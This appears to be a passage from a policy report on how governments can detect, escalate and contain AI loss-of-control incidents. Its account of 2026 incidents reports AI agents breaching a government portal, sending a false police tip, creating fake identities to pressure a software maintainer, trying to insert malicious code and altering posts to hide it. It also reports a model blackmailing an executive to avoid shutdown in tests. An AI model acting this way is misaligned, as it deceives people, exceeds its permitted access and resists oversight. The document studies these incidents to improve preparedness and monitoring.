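Detection depends mostly on tests and monitoring by the companies that build the models, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. For escalation, the next stage, nobody has set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Ordinary cybersecurity tools are essential for containment, the last stage, but may be insufficient, and any measure may come too late if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

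Somani and colleagues proposed a shared definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, and escalation procedures that companies would rehearse regularly. They also asked governments to consider mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Most of these measures are cheap compared with a generator or a stockpile.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, tried to fill the gap in detection with *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). It borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. An analyst first lists *indicators*, things that would suggest trouble, and then collects *indications*, documented cases of those things happening. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual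 drift in a model's behaviour.

They pair the indicators with warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 means that the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in ordinary use, and level 3 covers repeated ones. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. Level 5 means that the means of control have failed.

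A scale like this could give officials the threshold they lack, and the distinction between an indicator and an indication is useful. But according to the report, all seven indicators had already appeared in experiments, academic research and deployed systems. Since these warning signs are present from the start, the scale can inform officials only if the steps between its levels are clear.

The incident that AISI disclosed in 2026 is hard to place on the scale. An agent in a test created fake identities to win a software maintainer's trust, and altered its earlier posts to make them look harmless. That seems to meet two of the conditions for level 4, since it combined deception, manipulation and unauthorised action with an attempt at concealment. But it happened during an evaluation, which points to level 1, and caused no known harm. The scale separates research from ordinary use, but this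 agent was dealing with real people during a test.

Definitions cause a similar problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or undo what the system does. They quote a US Senate bill of September 2025 whose definition covers a system operating beyond its intended scope, or otherwise behaving unpredictably in ways harmful to humanity. Some of the 2026 incidents could count as loss of control under the bill's definition, but none would under the first. An entry that covers both a mistaken web form and the end of human control isn't much more useful to planners than the Welsh "disruption event".

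The think tank has also run two table-top exercises, which it says showed a gap in policymakers' understanding of what loss of control could involve. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger programme of three exercises, which RAND, AISI and the Canadian institute Mila designed for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

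In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety limits and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Any influence the ministers had over FlowGPT's developer did not help them control the new model.

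The officials debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. They had no trustworthy way to judge the model's risks and had to rely on what its developer told them. Acting against that developer would have meant admitting that the state had backed the wrong company. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help during the crisis.

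The officials wanted agreed thresholds, reviews of cyber defences, independent experts, and arrangements for getting information from developers. They also found specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings.

These findings come from at most 60 people, and nobody scored their decisions or compared them with those of officials who had prepared differently. Participants in an exercise about AI will also tend to conclude that governments should do more about AI. Still, working through one event revealed what the governments lacked, which is what advocates of naming say a scenario should do. FlowGPT was a case of criminal misuse, so any help it gives in preparing for loss of control would be spillover.

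### The incidents of 2026

RAND published its findings on 1 July 2026. Twelve days earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, and nobody in the government knew.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

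OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency responsible. Staff saw the message the next day, almost 36 hours later, and after a weekend confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

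News of the agent's break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in, another 29 before it told anyone in Australia, and nine more while the news moved through the government.

Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained about OpenAI's share of the delay. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports his anger at the months of silence. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, writes that Albanese raised the case in a speech at the United Nations and that the breach may have affected three other government systems.

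In the second, smaller case, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip on 18 July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never passed it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, so most of the delay came before Anthropic knew there was something to report.

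AISI found its own incident much faster. During tests from 25 to 28 July, it let agents use the open internet and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure what the models could do at their most dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen involved a single Anthropic model, mostly in one sustained line of activity. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

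*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January, which staff found in August while preparing records for an outside evaluator.

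| Incident in 2026 | When the agent acted | When its operator noticed | When the people affected heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Emailed on 10 September |
| Anthropic model, Philadelphia police website | 18 July | More than two months later | 7 October |
| Agents in an AISI security test | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Before AISI published its report |
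| Anthropic model, another organisation's systems | January | August | By 9 September |

### Which of the five steps failed

Naming didn't fail in any simple sense. RAND wrote in July 2025 about autonomous systems escaping oversight, the EU code included loss of control in its list of four risks, and in February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology named almost exactly this behaviour. Yet AISI was still surprised by its own agents, even though it exists largely to study such behaviour.

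The institute said it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved. It had also imagined the agents using the internet to download tools and hadn't expected them to approach real people. So the general danger was on the list, but nobody was watching for a test that affected the outside world. The AI lists describe catastrophes, while the first events were minor incidents involving agents that the developers or testers were running themselves. British planners before 2020 made the opposite mistake about scale, since they had listed a small coronavirus outbreak and got a huge one.

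Responsibility for an incident is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic both have teams for safety and security. Four Australian offices that might have taken charge of the incident heard about it only after nine days, which suggests that nobody had decided in advance who would handle it.

Services Australia had a plan for an outsider reporting a flaw in its software, and it worked. Staff read the inbox daily, checked the claim and began to fix the weakness. But the agency seems to have had no procedure for the more alarming half of the message, that a company's own agent had already been inside the system. OpenAI probably made this worse by sending the news to a public tip-off address, the same route an amateur bug report would take.

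The clearest failure was in capability. In three of the four cases, most or all of the delay came before the operator noticed anything. Reporting rules can't shorten that part of the delay, because a company can't report what it hasn't seen. According to BCLP, the EU code gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Australian case may not have been serious enough to count, and the deadlines apply to reports to an EU office. But if a similar rule had applied from the day OpenAI recorded the breach, it would have removed up to 24 of the 92 days, and none of the 54 days before OpenAI recorded it.

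Rehearsal had hardly begun, but RAND's exercises identified two of the gaps that Australia then ran into, the missing threshold and the dependence on whatever a developer chooses to share. This is good evidence that a scenario can expose a weakness that matters in a different event, since the exercise was about criminals and the breach was not. It's weaker evidence that exercises lead to preparation. Somani and colleagues had reported the missing thresholds 11 months before RAND published the results of the exercises, and had asked governments to consider mandatory reporting 13 months before the Australian email. Australia didn't take part in the exercises, and a few weeks would have been too short for anyone to act on the results. The sequence is still uncomfortably like Exercise Cygnus, in which officials identified gaps and then left most of them unfixed.

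The defences improved only after the incidents, as South Korea's did after MERS, though the incidents did far less harm than that outbreak. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that monitors in real time for signs that a model is probing its test environment or has unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These measures required no knowledge that wasn't available a year earlier.

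The table includes only incidents that somebody found and disclosed, so its delays are probably shorter than those for incidents that nobody has found yet. None of the four was a loss of control in the strict sense, because the agents stopped when their runs ended. The cases test detection and notification, but they provide very little evidence about whether anyone could contain a system that kept going.

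### What general preparation would cover

Events in 2026 give critics of lists some support. AISI detected its incident through general security monitoring, "not through monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran". A spam filter stopped the false murder tip, and an ordinary code review stopped the malicious software. None of these defences was built with an AI emergency in mind. AISI says standard cyber hygiene remains the most effective response.

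However, general defences did badly in Australia. Services Australia evidently didn't notice an intruder in its portal, and learned of it 84 days later, when staff read the email from the intruder's owner. AISI also admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on individual people's vigilance.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) extends the all-hazards case to global catastrophes, arguing that policy too often deals with one risk at a time and so misses measures that would reduce several at once. Sepasspour (2023), in *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, gives a reason to expect such measures to exist: nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and advanced technologies share drivers such as geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advance. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas go further,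 arguing that a focus on discrete hazards is too narrow because catastrophe could also come from weaknesses in society and from processes that look harmless one at a time. The passive route to loss of control would be an example.

This reasoning is strongest for dealing with the consequences of a disaster. Stored food, hospitals that can run without the grid and a government that can make decisions quickly would help whatever had gone wrong. The reasoning is weaker for prevention, because measures such as vaccines and securing an AI developer's models address particular threats. Quarantelli's doubts about applying disaster planning to catastrophes are also relevant.

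Four functions matter most in an AI emergency, and many organisations already have the general part of each. The right-hand column lists the parts that general preparation seems unlikely to supply.

| Function | General version | What AI may add |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Network monitoring, tip-off addresses | Checks on what agents did, by the people who run them |
| Notification | Reports to a cyber security agency | Contacts and deadlines agreed with AI developers |
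| Shutdown authority | Power to disconnect one's own systems | Legal power over a developer or a computing provider |
| Continuity of services | Manual procedures, spare equipment | A way to work without the AI system being shut down |

Detection needs specialised tools partly because there are so many records. After the missed January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic's own model, Claude, then reviewed. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute would need about 85 working years. A model that checks another from the same family might share the fault it is looking for, but this search did find all four known incidents again.

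The usual argument for AI-specific plans is speed. Suppose, for illustration, that a runaway system doubled the number of computers it controlled every day. The number would grow 512-fold in the nine days the Australian warning took to get from an inbox to the prime minister's office, and by about 3 per cent in the hour AISI needed to stop its tests. The two organisations had different tasks, since AISI was switching off its own machines. A government that must first find out which company to call, and whether it can compel that company to act, will take days to do what a laboratory can do in an hour. Settling shutdown authority beforehand is meant to avoid that delay.

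Nobody can improvise legal powers during a crisis, so they are a strong candidate for specific preparation by the test suggested in the earlier allocation example. The House of Lords Library lists two proposals from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. One is for several countries to build off switches symmetrically, and the other is to make cloud providers legally liable when their machines run AI systems that have escaped control. Neither would work well against open-weight models running on private computers, as the officials in RAND's second round found.

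Another worry is that a hostile AI system could read the emails in which officials discussed shutting it down, or send convincing false ones. A plan that depended on email would then fail. Skilled human hackers also read their victims' messages, and security teams already know to switch to a separate channel. On the evidence so far, AI adds the ability to deceive at scale with little effort. AISI's agent invented several people to pressure one maintainer, and a crisis team might have to verify who it was talking to at every step. Exchanging telephone numbers in advance and making a habit of calling back would solve much of this problem for almost no money.

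The more a hospital or ministry relies on an AI service, the more serious an emergency its shutdown would be, and the harder it becomes for a minister to order one. A continuity plan for losing a major AI service would be worthwhile even if no AI system ever misbehaved, because an ordinary outage would have the same effect and call for the same plan.

Most of what an AI emergency requires thus looks like good cyber security and crisis management, with a few cheap additions. That favours adding an AI supplement to general preparedness over creating a separate AI programme. The case for a separate programme would be stronger if agents became able to keep running against their operators' wishes, because general preparedness can't replace containment, which Somani and colleagues think still needs advances in technical safety research.

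### Whether the warnings cry wolf

Many people suspect that warnings about AI are exaggerated, and even officials who issue them seem to share the suspicion. In October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, raised the possibility that autonomous systems could evade human control. The House of Lords Library quotes him as adding that he would choose his words carefully "given the risk of hype and scaremongering". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues complain that policymakers treat loss of control as science fiction.

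The charge combines two predictions, only one of which has come true so far. The first was that agents would sometimes act outside their instructions, deceive people and access systems without authorization, which has happened repeatedly. The second is that AI systems will escape human control with catastrophic results. The Lords briefing reported at the start of 2026 that experts agreed AI systems could not then undermine human control but disagreed about when, if ever, they would.

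Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against the second prediction if it means a small chance each year, but strong evidence against it if it means near certainty by a stated date. A story with dates in it, such as *AI 2027*, is therefore easier to prove wrong than a register entry. That is a strength, but if a date passes without the predicted event, readers may dismiss the whole danger and take the next warning less seriously. The British government reduces this risk a little by stating that its scenarios are not predictions.

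No study in this literature has measured whether people respond less to AI warnings after earlier ones came to nothing. Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophic headlines didn't reduce concern about AI's present harms, but that finding addresses a separate criticism, that such warnings distract people. It is also unclear whether the 2026 incidents will make officials more or less responsive to warnings. Some will conclude that the warnings were right, while others may note that the incidents led only to a hacked statistics portal and a message in a spam folder.

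Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make the risk a national priority. The argument needs the same qualification as Oliver Letwin's about unlikely catastrophes, because somebody could make the same claim about many hazards on a list. Nobody can derive the 5 per cent from past frequencies. It reasonably shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on thinking catastrophe likely, but a minister can't use it to decide how much to spend.

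### Whether publishing scenarios can cause harm

Describing AI catastrophe scenarios could make them slightly more likely, a concern that doesn't apply to flood registers. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, including stories and analyses in which AI systems deceive people and resist being switched off. A model might learn from these how an AI system is supposed to behave.

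The main evidence comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of its Claude Opus 4 model. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model adopted manipulative strategies in up to 96 per cent of test scenarios when its continued operation seemed to be under threat. In one simulated company, it threatened to reveal an executive's affair after reading that it would be shut down. Models from other developers behaved similarly. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic's later conclusion that the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

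That is Anthropic's considered opinion about its own model, which it is better placed than anyone else to judge, but it also suits Anthropic to trace bad behaviour to the internet rather than to its own methods. Similar results from other companies fit the explanation, since they all train on much the same text, but would fit a fault in shared training methods just as well. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing the behaviour of otherwise identical models trained with and without such text.

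Even if the explanation is right, it does not follow that planners should stop publishing. Films, novels and decades of online argument contain far more about rebellious machines than all risk registers combined, so a government that kept its own entry secret would hardly change the training data. A list of indicators may also teach a model a different lesson than a story does, because it describes deception as a fault to detect, not from the machine's point of view. The concern applies more to narrative scenarios, because the vividness that makes them persuasive to people could also make them instructive to a model.

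Developers have other remedies too. Anthropic says its newer models no longer show the blackmail behaviour, and no one had to withdraw the stories to achieve this. The claim covers the kind of test the company knew about, and models can behave differently when they recognise a test. But it suggests that training can remove at least part of the effect, whatever its size.

Not naming scenarios would also have drawbacks. Anthropic's alignment researchers argue on their blog that concrete cases give developers something to measure. Once people can point to an agent altering records or hiding a change to a program, they can look for the same behavior elsewhere and build safeguards against it. This is the usual argument for naming scenarios, and the search that followed the January incident illustrates it.

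The more immediate risk of publication is that a reader copies a method. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of the organisations involved and some of the detail, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. AI agents can also read what is published. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Planners don't need details of a method to prepare. A register entry can record that an agent might enter a government system, how soon the department expects to hear of it and who can order a shutdown, without explaining how the agent would get in.
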